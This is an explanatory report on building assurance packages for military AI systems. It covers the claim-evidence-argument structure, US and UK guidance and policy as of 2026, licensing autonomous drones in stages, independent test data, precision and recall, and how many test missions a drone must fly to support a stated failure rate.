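# Assurance packages for military AI systems: combining test evidence with evidence from other sources

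## What an assurance package is

An assurance package is the set of documents that officials use to decide whether a military AI system is reliable and safe enough to field. It contains a claim about the system, evidence for that claim, an argument linking the evidence to the claim, and supporting documents such as test plans and signed approvals. Some of the evidence comes from formal tests, and the rest comes from other sources, such as design analyses, records of the training data, and security and legal reviews. Deciding to field a system also means accepting its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developers have reduced it. The risk owner is the person with the authority to accept that risk.

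Most of the public material on such packages comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. In September 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that restored "Department of War" as a secondary title for the US Department of Defense. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025), officials may use the title in correspondence, ceremonies and non-statutory documents.

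### Claim, evidence and argument

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Most of its authors worked at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), so the definition is close to an official one. Under this definition, a system can still fail even when there were good grounds for confidence in it. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, published by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the British Ministry of Defence, likewise says that assurance guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety.

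A claim is a statement about the system that must hold for the system to be acceptable in a stated use. Kapusta and colleagues start every case from the same broad claim, which repeats their definition of assurance, and have developers split it into narrower ones. For software that marks military vehicles in drone video for a human analyst, one claim specific enough to gather evidence on might be that the software finds nearly all armoured vehicles in daylight over open country. Another might be that the analyst can spot a wrong mark in time to overrule it.

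The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the part newcomers are most likely to overlook. Suppose the software found 95 per cent of the vehicles in a set of recorded videos. That figure supports a claim about next month's missions only if the recordings resemble those missions in terrain, altitude and camouflage. It also matters whether the videos' labels are correct and whether the aircraft will carry the version of the software that the testers used. A written argument sets out each of these steps so that a reviewer can challenge the weakest.

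The claim, the evidence and the argument together form an assurance case. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how a team builds one. The team breaks the top claim into subclaims until each is concrete, then gathers evidence from testing, analysis, simulation, design documents and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification). It also lists and answers "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. Dstl wants developers to look for negative evidence by trying to make the system misbehave, and warns that a team that finds none probably has not looked hard enough.

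An assurance package contains more than the assurance case. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), for example, the test and evaluation master plan must include "model cards", short documents on what a model can and cannot do, and "data cards", which explain how a dataset was created. Test organisations also work to obtain the developer's assurance documents on safety, software, hardware and mission performance.

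Official documents use several names for the package or for large parts of it. The American guidebook uses both "body of evidence" and "assurance case". British guidance uses "assurance case" and "safety case", and the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) uses "dependability case". Kapusta and colleagues add an "assurance plan", which records how a team intends to establish and maintain assurance. These terms overlap but are not interchangeable. A safety case, for example, may not cover how well the system does its job.

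The Pentagon already has established processes for performance testing, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, each with its own paperwork. The reason to combine the evidence in one package is that, as Kapusta and colleagues argue, an AI system can satisfy every one of these processes and still have a serious flaw. In their example, a penetration testing team looks for familiar software weaknesses but never checks whether subtly altered inputs could fool the model. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts meet their reliability targets, without realising that such inputs could send the robot into an unsafe manoeuvre. Both approve the system, and neither has examined this danger. Putting their reports side by side would not expose it either. Somebody has to write down the claim that the robot moves safely while an enemy interferes with its sensors, and then notice that neither report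 supports it.

### Evidence from tests and from elsewhere

Test evidence consists of results from planned trials, live or simulated, under recorded conditions. Armed forces have long divided these trials into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check whether components, and later the whole system, meet their technical specifications and the terms of the contract. Operational testing checks whether the system can accomplish its mission when typical users operate it under conditions as close as possible to combat. For the vehicle-marking software, a developmental test might compare the marks with the correct labels on thousands of images. An operational test would have ordinary analysts use the software during an exercise in which an opposing force hides its vehicles, and check whether the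 analysts found them in time to be useful.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that the US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases, developmental and operational. A design that fails developmental testing returns to the engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it goes back to developmental testing; if it passes, the service clears it for fielding. The study concludes that this sequence served the Air Force well for some 70 years but fails for AI. Developers retrain models as conditions change, so there is no final version to pass from one phase to the next. Realistic testing is another difficulty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, describes operationally realistic, real-world testing of increasingly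 capable and adaptive systems within the UK as neither practical nor affordable.

Testing would leave gaps even with a generous budget. The National Academies warn that a fielded model is certain to meet conditions that its training data lacked, and no test programme can stage them all. Testers also cannot calculate how a learned system will behave between tested points, because a small change in the input can change the output abruptly and, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, there is no underlying theory from which to infer that behaviour.

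This is where non-test evidence comes in. The term covers all other support for a claim, and most of it falls under two headings:

- Design evidence comes from how engineers designed and built the system. A record of where the training images came from is a plain example. If every image shows desert in summer, a reviewer has reason to doubt the software's performance in snow before anyone has flown it over snow.
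- Compliance evidence shows that the system met a legal, policy, security or ethical requirement. A signed cybersecurity authorisation is one such record. It tells the risk owner that the responsible officials examined the system's security and accepted it, and it has almost no bearing on whether the model can tell a tank from a tractor.

A system that is already in use somewhere also has a service history, which is another kind of non-test evidence. Dstl instead divides the evidence into evidence about the development process and evidence about the product. Under that scheme, a supplier's good track record is process evidence and offers only limited assurance, while test results and service history are both product evidence. The choice of scheme matters little in practice as long as the argument makes clear what each item is meant to support.

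### Reliability and safety

An assurance package needs evidence of both reliability and safety, which are different properties. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022), a slide presentation by the CDAO's head of testing, defines reliability as the probability that a system performs correctly during a specific time. For software that classifies images, reliability is more naturally measured per decision than per hour, as how often the system does its task correctly. Safety is how rarely the system causes harm.

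A driverless supply truck that brakes at every shadow may never hurt anyone, but it will always deliver its supplies late. A system that is reliable but unsafe is more worrying. Software that labels 99 vehicles in 100 correctly is reliable by most standards, but if it labels the hundredth, an ambulance, as an armoured carrier, the consequences depend on who or what acts on the label. An average score hides this because it counts harmless and lethal mistakes alike. The Department of Defense manual therefore lists system safety separately from the measure of how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly. It describes safety as minimising accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause "unnecessary harm". The word "unnecessary" is essential for a weapon, which is meant to cause some harm.

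In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a sensor that fails in fog. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will occur. The Kapusta framework takes both definitions from the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, but extends harm to include damage to mission outcomes. Reliability and safety therefore overlap, since a scout drone that misses an ambush has done its task badly and has also contributed to harm. They are still worth distinguishing because they require different evidence. Counting correct answers provides much of the evidence for reliability, but safety depends on rare events, which testers may never see, and on whatever could stop a wrong output from taking effect.

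How much assurance a system needs also depends on how widely the armed forces use it, which Dstl calls risk exposure. Suppose a vehicle makes an average of one harmful error per 10,000 hours of operation. The expected number of harmful errors is 0.1 for ten such vehicles running for 100 hours each, and 100 for a thousand vehicles running for 1,000 hours each. Evidence that would satisfy a sensible risk owner for a short trial could therefore be far too weak for the larger fleet.

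### From safety cases to "justified confidence"

The practice is older than military AI. In safety-critical engineering, the developer of a hazardous system often has to present a safety case, an explicit argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Showing that they followed good practice is not sufficient. By 2007 this was becoming standard in systems safety, according to the US National Research Council. Its committee on dependable software wanted the same for all critical software, and recommended that certifiers inspect an explicit claim and the evidence for it, and place the burden of proof on the developer.

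The committee was reacting to certification schemes that relied heavily on testing and on prescribed development processes. It found that even the largest test suites exercise too few of the possible paths through a program to show that the program is correct. Following a rigorous process does not by itself show that the product is dependable either. The committee still regarded testing as indispensable, since a test exercises the whole system and can catch flaws that analysis misses. It also needed process records to show that the software in the field is the software that was tested. But a case for high dependability would also need analysis of the design and the code.

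The committee's own account includes an awkward counterexample. Aviation software had an excellent safety record under DO-178B, a standard made up largely of process requirements. The committee attributed much of the benefit to the safety culture the standard encouraged, which is plausible but hard to verify. It also conceded that there was hardly any good data on software failures or on which development methods work. Its recommendation therefore rested on engineering judgement and the observation that the elements of the approach had worked in practice for more than a decade, not on a measured comparison between certification regimes.

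The 2007 advice only partly applies to learned systems. The committee expected compelling evidence only for components small and simple enough that analysts could tie their code directly to the property in question. A neural network is neither small nor simple, and its decision rules come from patterns in training data rather than from a programmer, so analysts have much less to examine. They can still use some of the old approach if a small, conventional component can keep the network's mistakes from doing damage, but they need other kinds of evidence for the network itself.

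The Pentagon took up the general idea anyway. In 2016 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the department, proposed licensing autonomous systems. In 2022 the newly formed CDAO summed up its own approach on a slide as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". Elliott presented it that August, and the same line appears in slides on the CDAO website. Jane Pinelis, then chief of the office's AI assurance directorate, described the goal in similar terms in GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals for Warfighter Support*.

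The formula works well as a slogan, but a multiplication sign would be more accurate than the plus sign. A clever argument cannot make up for missing results, and even extensive results are worth little without an argument connecting them to the mission. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately let each programme and its stakeholders decide how much confidence is enough.

Assurance cases are also not a general requirement in the United States. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook describes them as one useful method among many, warns that they take considerable time and money to build and maintain, and states that it is not a directive. The British Ministry of Defence does have a directive on AI, JSP 936.

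## Stating the claim and the uses it covers

American programmes may not have to write an assurance case, but since 2020 Pentagon policy has called on them to define what each AI system is for. In February of that year the department adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the "Reliable" principle, as set out in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test and assure their safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses" throughout each capability's life.

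The words "within those defined uses" matter because a system's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose the vehicle-marking software finds 95 per cent of vehicles over open country and 60 per cent in forest. No single average describes its reliability, because the average depends on where a unit flies. It would be 91.5 per cent for a unit that meets forest on one mission in ten, and 77.5 per cent for a unit that meets it on half of them.

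A defined use is the mission, users, environment and system version that a claim is limited to. It includes the operating envelope, which is the range of physical and tactical conditions the claim covers, such as wind speed, light and enemy jamming.

### The status of the principle in 2026

The principle still stands, but it has less political support. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that does not mention the 2020 principles. Its passage on "Responsible AI" is about ideological "tuning" of models and vendors' restrictions on military use. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The 2020 principles also took effect through a memorandum, not a statute, so the board could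 presumably waive requirements that rest on them alone.

Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove, which goes somewhat beyond the text. The memorandum's passage on blockers covers data sharing, security authorisations, test and evaluation, certification and contracting, but not ethics. For anyone assembling an assurance package, the inclusion of testing and certification matters more.

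But Hegseth's memorandum does not revoke the principles. Nine months later, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them.

According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials acknowledge that in practice AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives figures from GAO's survey, which asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each in the summer of 2025. For four projects, respondents said that no requirement matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, six priorities from 2021. Four also said that their offices had not identified operational risks. GAO cautioned that ten cases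 cannot show how common these gaps are. The figures also do not show how many projects had a well-defined use, and the survey predates Hegseth's strategy.

### From a broad claim to a specific one

The principle asks for defined uses without explaining how to write one down. Kapusta and colleagues offer a procedure, built around a top-level claim that leaves developers four things to fill in:

- The system must perform "while operating within its defined scope", so somebody has to write the scope.
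- It must "achieve its intended outcomes", so somebody has to say what success looks like.
- It must do this "without introducing unacceptable risks". No system is free of risk, so the people responsible have to decide which risks they can tolerate, including the risk that they have misjudged the others.
- All of this must hold "throughout its lifecycle", from design to disposal.

Until developers supply those details, the claim could apply equally to a payroll assistant or a torpedo. Developers supply the details by splitting the claim into sub-claims. The framework has no standard list of sub-claims, so each team must work out its own. A team can check its list by asking whether every sub-claim could be true while the top-level claim was false. If so, a sub-claim is missing.

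The framework's first phase, "prepare", has eight steps:

1. Open an assurance plan with initial objectives, resources and a timeline.
2. Describe the need, including the mission, the operational environment, the present shortfall and the desired result.
3. Document the system's design, requirements and stakeholders, how people will use it, and the scope of its operations, including foreseeable misuse.
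4. Record what is specific to AI, such as the models, the data, the policies that apply, the interactions between the AI and people, and who is accountable.
5. Write the claims and sub-claims.
6. Decide what evidence the claims need, and how reviewers will examine and accept the case.
7. Complete the plan with activities, roles, a schedule and resources.
8. Write the rules for maintaining assurance once the system is in service.

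The team writes the scope before the claims, and decides what evidence it needs before collecting most of it. This order makes it harder for the team to fit its claim to whatever tests the system happened to pass. That can still happen, because Kapusta and colleagues expect teams to go back and revise earlier steps, often with good reason. A reviewer should therefore ask when the scope last changed, and whether a bad test result came just before.

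The next phase, "establish", is a loop. The team plans an assessment, conducts it and analyses the results. It makes improvements, then checks that it made them correctly and that they solved the problem. Finally, it has the assurance case reviewed and submits it for acceptance. The team repeats the loop until the stakeholders accept the case for the top-level claim. An "assessment" here can be a test, audit, inspection, survey, analysis or simulation. In early rounds, the team looks for hazards and tries out components; in later ones, it may check the whole system in realistic conditions. A separate phase for maintaining assurance begins after the system is fielded.

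The framework sets no acceptable level of performance or risk and prescribes no methods or roles, so the same procedure can be used for very different systems. As a result, the developer also writes the criteria that others will use to express their confidence in the developer's work. A supplier with a deadline has an incentive to choose criteria that are easy to meet, and nothing in the framework itself prevents this. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the process, and leave templates and examples to future work.

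### Licensing a system like a driver

The Institute for Defense Analyses had proposed a more concrete way to set limits nine years earlier, in work for the Air Force Research Laboratory. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) starts from the driving licence. A licence lets its holder drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. Driving a bus or a motorcycle requires a separate licence, and a basic licence does not allow its holder to run a commercial limousine service. The authority grants a licence on mixed evidence, such as the applicant's age, a driving course, a road test and any earlier licence history, and nobody takes the licence as proof that the driver will never crash.

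An autonomous system would likewise receive a licence for specified missions, in specified environments, under a specified way of operating. Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High wind pushes it off its intended path and also spoils its estimates of its own speed, which becomes dangerous near trees, buildings and utility poles. The drone would therefore earn its licences in stages:

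1. light wind over flat terrain;
2. either heavier wind or terrain with obstacles, under separate licences, but not both together;
3. general operations, including heavier wind among obstacles.

Licences could also widen in other ways. For example, a system might qualify to operate under close human control before it qualifies to act alone. This approach also suits AI agents with restricted permissions.

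Tate and colleagues list six activities that licensing would require over a system's life:

- **Explicit requirements.** The team states what safety and effectiveness mean for the system, precisely enough to test.
- **Formal methods during development.** Engineers have to commit to formal verification when they choose the architecture, because later changes can invalidate the proofs.
- **Normative models.** These are independent standards of good behaviour against which testers score what the system did. Such a model need not know the best route through rough terrain to count getting stuck as a bad result.
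- **A virtual test bed.** It runs the system's actual code in a simulated environment and can stand in for parts that engineers have not yet built.
- **Run-time monitoring.** Software checks the system's behaviour while it operates.
- **Periodic recertification.** A system that learns can change after its licence is granted, so testers must examine it again. The new licence might be wider or narrower than the old one.

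The comparison with drivers is helpful, but it assumes too much about the machine. An examiner can judge a learner in half an hour because people share a great deal of perception and common sense, so nobody checks whether the applicant can recognise a lorry from behind in the rain. An examiner cannot assume the same abilities in a learned system. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, warns that testers do not even know all the factors that affect an autonomous system, let alone how it behaves between the conditions they try. A machine's licence therefore has to state many conditions that a human's can leave out.

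The 2016 work was also only a proposal, and it did not license any drones. It concluded that the methods of the time were insufficient to support fielding systems that learn. It also found little practical guidance on how to combine licences for separate modules into one for the whole system.

### The claim for a reconnaissance drone

An operator gives a hypothetical drone, much like theirs, a target area, and the drone plans its own route, flies there, films and returns. Its developers claim that it will have fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 1,000 missions when it runs one particular version of its software and flies in daylight and light wind over flat ground.

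Each term needs a definition that a tester can apply. A mission is one flight, from launch to landing. A dangerous failure occurs when the drone hits something, comes down out of control or leaves its assigned area, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A safe return with useless film is not a dangerous failure, so the package needs a separate claim about how often the drone does its job. "Light wind" might mean less than 5 metres per second, and "flat ground" has to mean ground with no hills, trees, buildings or poles near the route. The software version is the exact build that the testers flew.

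Sub-claims follow from these definitions. The drone must keep close to its planned path, estimate its speed correctly and turn back while it still has enough battery. It hardly needs to detect buildings, because the claim excludes them. Dropping any one limit changes what the team has to show:

| Limit dropped | What could now go wrong | What the team would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | The camera picks up less detail, and a model trained on daytime images meets unfamiliar scenes | Night flights, night-time training data and perhaps another sensor |
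| Light wind | The drone drifts off its path and misjudges its speed | Flights in measured winds up to a new limit |
| Flat ground | Trees, buildings and poles stand in the drone's way | A sub-claim that the drone detects obstacles in time to avoid them, with evidence |
| One software version | A new version may plan a different route from the same information | New tests, or a convincing argument that the old results still apply |

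Removing two limits together can create a danger that removing either one alone does not, so the institute's drone needs a further licence for wind and obstacles combined. Suppose the drone plans to pass trees at a distance of 5 metres, and strays from its path by up to 1 metre in light wind and 8 metres in strong wind. It can fly safely past trees in light wind and over an empty field in strong wind, but it may crash among trees in strong wind, even though it passed both earlier tests.

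A few missions outside the limits can also raise the overall failure rate above the claimed one. Suppose the drone has 0.5 dangerous failures per 1,000 missions inside its limits and 20 per 1,000 in strong wind among trees. If one mission in ten takes place in those worse conditions, the developers' claim is still true for missions inside the limits, but the unit's overall rate is 2.45 per 1,000, more than twice what they claimed. The overall rate stays below 1 per 1,000 only if fewer than about one mission in 39 takes place in those conditions.

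The software limit is the hardest to keep. The Department of War wants vendors' newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and intends to make this a main criterion when it buys models. The order concerns leading commercial models and may never apply to a small drone's navigation software, but a similar schedule would make the claim harder to support. The claim allows less than one dangerous failure in 1,000 missions, but a unit that flew 20 missions a day would complete only 600 on one version before the next arrived. Unless the developers could show that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, there would always be little experience with any single version.

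### Whether narrow claims survive combat

An enemy has good reason to push the drone outside its limits. Troops who learn that it flies by day over open ground will move at night through woods. They may also jam its satellite signal. The claim does not mention jamming, so the developers would need either another limit or separate evidence. Friendly forces will have reasons to exceed the limits too. A commander with a patrol under fire may launch the drone in a gale because nothing else is available. On this view, the narrow claim covers only peacetime use, and the months spent supporting it only delay a useful tool. Hegseth's strategy similarly treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and directs officials to approach such trade-offs as if the country were at war.

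The objection is partly right, because a team that sets its limits to suit the test range rather than the places where the unit will fight can end up with excellent evidence about missions the unit doesn't fly. Tate and colleagues would allow early fielding only if the restricted system were still useful enough to be worth having. If scouts in the intended theatre work mostly at night, the daylight drone fails that condition, however good its record.

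But widening the claim would not improve the drone's performance in a gale. With the narrow claim, the commander at least knows that nobody has shown the drone to be safe in such wind, and can weigh a likely crash against the patrol's need. If a broad claim rested on the same calm-weather flights, the commander would be taking the same risk without knowing it.

Tate and colleagues expect data from limited fielding to help justify wider licences, but this will work better for some limits than for others. A thousand calm flights provide plenty of evidence about the motors and battery but very little about gusts among trees, because a unit that respects its licence never flies in those conditions. Evidence for the wider claim would have to come mainly from deliberate tests.

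Developers can also build some limits into the drone. It can measure wind and light and block a launch when either is outside its limits, though it may not detect that an enemy is feeding it a false position. A strict block could ground the drone when a patrol needs it. A warning that the commander can override would avoid this, and if the drone recorded every flight made after an override, testers would also gain some of the strong-wind data that flights within the licence cannot provide.

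## What test results can show

Engineers test a drone like this one in stages, starting long before it flies. They check its trained model on stored images, then the model installed in the drone, and finally the whole drone with the soldiers who will use it. A good result at one stage justifies moving to the next, but it cannot replace the next test, because new things can go wrong at each stage.

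The main American rules for operational testing of AI are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense issued in December 2024. They focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leave out generative AI. They may change soon, because the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would re-examine and overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals. However, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no change between December 2024 and April 2026 to the instruction that the manual implements. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government teams non-binding advice on testing during development.

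### The four datasets

Under the Department of Defense manual, developers and testers use four sets of data for each model:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns its patterns from these examples | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model on the same examples | Yes |
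| Independent test | Testers estimate how the model will perform in operations | No |

The validation data come from the same population as the training data, and the test data may too. If the developers collected all their images at one range in one summer, a model could score well on all three sets and still fail in winter. The independent set must share no examples with the others, represent real operations, and include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions as well as faulty inputs. Some of its examples may be synthetic. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help them build and maintain the test data.

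Testers withhold the independent set because developers who can see a test will fit their model to it, even if nobody means to cheat. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each right 90 per cent of the time, and tests them all on the same 500 images. Their scores will differ by chance. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 92.5 per cent, and the team will pick that version and report its score. On images that weren't used to choose it, that version would score about 90 per cent.

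Test images can be kept secret from the developers and still make a poor test. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a common practice in which developers set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing and may split off independent sets from that portion. If the full collection shows only desert, a random tenth of it will too. A test set can also become less independent over time. If testers tell the developers which images the model got wrong, and the developers retrain it on similar ones, the next score will overstate the model's performance. Testers therefore need a supply of new examples.

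### How closely the test data match the real world

The Department of Defense manual tells operational testers to define what counts as an adequate test, and suggests two kinds of measurement. One compares the test set with the training set, because if the two are nearly identical, a high score may show little more than that the model memorized its training data. The other compares the test set with the operating environment, in particular checking whether the test set contains the combinations of features that occur there.

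Combinations matter here for the same reason as with wind and trees. Take four features of the drone's missions: the sun's height, the ground surface, the wind and the length of the flight. If each has three levels, there are 81 combinations of all four features and 54 pairs of levels from two different features, such as low sun with wet ground. A test set that contains 48 of those pairs covers 89 per cent of them, and the testers can collect data for the six missing pairs next.

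Nine well-chosen flights can cover all 54 pairs, so this method is attractive when flights are expensive. But such designs rely on the system behaving predictably between the tested points, so the Department of Defense guidebook warns that they may be insufficient for machine learning. Measuring coverage is more useful for identifying a poor test set than for proving that a good one is sufficient. The manual gives no formula or minimum score for either comparison, so a reviewer has to ask which features the testers chose to measure and why.

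### Accuracy, precision and recall

The test plan must also include measures of the model's performance, such as accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose the drone has a model that checks whether its landing spot is blocked. Testers try it on 10,000 images, of which 100 show a blocked spot. The model flags 120 images, and 90 of those flags are correct.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct. The model correctly flags 90 images and correctly passes 9,870, so its accuracy is 99.6 per cent.
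- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent.
- **Recall** is the share of blocked spots that the model finds. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent.

Accuracy is the least useful of these when the dangerous case is rare. A model that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate on these images but would allow a landing on any obstacle. The Department of Defense gives the similar example of an imaginary terrorism predictor that is right 99.99999 per cent of the time because it always predicts no attack.

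None of the three figures is a mission failure rate. The images do not show how often something blocks the landing spot in service, or how the drone responds to the model's answers. Suppose the spot is blocked on 1 mission in 200, and the drone takes 20 images as it descends and climbs away if the model flags any of them. If the model has 90 per cent recall on single images and its misses are unrelated, it will almost never miss an obstacle in all 20. But recall would also be 90 per cent if the model recognised every obstacle except the one in ten covered by camouflage netting. It would then miss those obstacles in all 20 images, and the drone would have 0.5 landing collisions per 1,000 missions, half the number the claim allows.

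A false alarm is also more likely over a whole mission than on a single image. The model wrongly flags 30 of the 9,900 clear images, or 0.3 per cent. If each landing involves 20 images with unrelated errors, false alarms would interrupt about 6 per cent of clear landings. A drone with a low battery may not be able to try again.

Developers can make a system less useful by optimising it for the wrong metric. In a hypothetical case from the guidebook, a contractor earns incentive payments for detecting chemical attacks. It then penalises missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms multiply, perhaps until the detector is useless. The common F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not solve this, because it weights them equally and a commander rarely would. The guidebook therefore advises testers to find out which metric the developers are optimising and to check with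 users that it reflects their priorities.

### Test results before purchase

A buyer can obtain test scores for AI models before signing a contract. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025) describes a platform built to test suppliers' models on defence tasks. The ministry's Defence AI Centre developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry uses the results to choose which products its procurement teams should examine further, and gives suppliers feedback so they can improve their models. The ministry aimed to have the platform running by March 2026.

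The main benefit for an assurance package is that the ministry, not the supplier, chooses the test. Every supplier also faces the same test, which makes the scores easier to compare than figures from sales brochures. But picking a winner from a large field inflates the winning score, just as picking the best of 20 versions does. If 100 models were each right 90 per cent of the time and took a test of 500 images, the top score would average more than 93 per cent. The ministry should therefore test the winner again on new data before it puts a score in the package. Repeated feedback also inflates scores if suppliers use it to tune their products to the Arena's tasks.

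The UK Ministry of Defence describes the Arena as a step before the fuller testing that precedes deployment, but also predicts that the Arena will eventually provide "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. That may come true for comparing models, but it cannot be true of the landing check, because the danger there also depends on the camera, the autopilot and the battery.

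### From the model to the whole drone

Installing a model on a drone can change it, because engineers may have to compress it to fit the small processor or convert it to another format. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to consider the effects of these changes. The model also receives different inputs in flight. The camera vibrates and images arrive late, so the autopilot may act on an answer that is half a second out of date. Testers therefore have to examine how the model interacts with the drone's other parts and with the people using it, and what happens when it makes a mistake.

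The operational trial adds those people. Testers collect data on whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can recognise odd behaviour in time to react. An operator who notices the drone drifting may land it before it hits anything, but may not be watching if they trust it too much. A trial with the manufacturer's pilots would measure a different combination of human and machine from the one used in war.

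At each stage, somebody has to decide whether the system did the right thing. In oracle-based testing, testers do this by comparing the system's behaviour with a source of the right answer outside the system, called an oracle. For the landing check, the oracle might be a person who inspected the spot on foot. For the drone's estimate of its own position, it might be a tracking radar on the test range. Finding an oracle is often hard, and the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) call it the main challenge in testing AI-based systems, because testers who do not know what result to expect cannot tell whether the system has passed.

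Route planning shows the difficulty, since many routes may be acceptable and nobody knows the best one. Testers can still use partial standards:

- They can check rules that any good route must obey, such as staying inside the assigned area and keeping a battery reserve. The normative models that Tate and colleagues proposed work in this way.
- They can change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. If they turn the map, the target and the wind by 90 degrees, the route should turn too. Engineers call this metamorphic testing.
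- They can give the same task to two planners and investigate where they disagree, which the manual calls differential testing.

All of these can expose errors, but a pass is weaker evidence than a match with a known correct answer. A planner may follow every rule the testers thought of but break one they missed. It may also make the same mistake whichever way the map is turned, and two planners trained on similar data may produce the same bad route.

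### How many missions the drone must fly

The developers claim that the drone has fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 1,000 missions. Flying 1,000 missions without a dangerous failure would not establish this, because a drone that averaged one per 1,000 missions would still have a 37 per cent chance of doing so.

Testers usually want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which they express as 95 per cent confidence. If the true failure rate is 0.001, the probability of *n* missions without a failure is (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. The testers therefore need the smallest *n* for which

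(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2, so the drone must fly 2,995 missions without a dangerous failure. The 95 per cent means that a drone whose true rate of dangerous failure is 1 in 1,000 missions or worse would pass this test no more than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this drone has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the claim, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Prior confidence in the drone can sometimes reduce the number of missions required.

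A test that allows one failure needs more missions, because a bad drone now has two ways to pass. It can finish with no failures or with exactly one, so the condition becomes

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ + *n* × 0.001 × (1 − 0.001)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 4,740 missions. Allowing two failures takes about 6,300.

The testers have to choose one of these plans in advance. If they plan for no failures, see one, and then continue to 4,740 missions in the hope of seeing no more, a drone at the limit has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. The package should therefore include the original test plan as well as the final count.

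A drone that meets the claim can easily fail the shorter test. If its true rate is 0.5 failures per 1,000 missions, half the rate the claim allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of flying 2,995 missions without a failure. Even at 0.1 per 1,000, it would fail the test about one time in four. Developers who expect to pass on the first attempt need a drone that is far better than their claim, or a longer test that allows some failures.

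The figure of 2,995 also applies only to the average over all missions. A risk owner might want to know that the drone meets the limit in each of 12 sets of conditions, such as three bands of light wind in four kinds of daylight. Showing this separately for each set would take 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 missions without a failure, or nearly five years at 20 missions a day. Spreading the original 2,995 missions evenly over the 12 sets would give about 250 in each, and 250 missions without a failure support only a claim of fewer than about 12 failures per 1,000.

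The larger number is needed only if the unit may face a different mix of conditions from the mix in the test, for example because it spends a whole season in one kind of light.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation is valid only if the test missions are independent and representative of missions in service, and the system does not change.

Flights on the same day may not be independent, because they share the same weather. Suppose a certain haze occurs on one day in 50, and on those days one drone in ten crashes. The overall rate is 2 failures per 1,000 missions, twice the limit. The formula gives such a drone about a 0.25 per cent chance of completing 3,000 missions without a failure. But if the testers fly 100 missions a day for 30 days, they have a 55 per cent chance of never encountering the haze, in which case the drone will pass. Spreading the 3,000 flights over many more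 days would make the trial much more informative, but slower.

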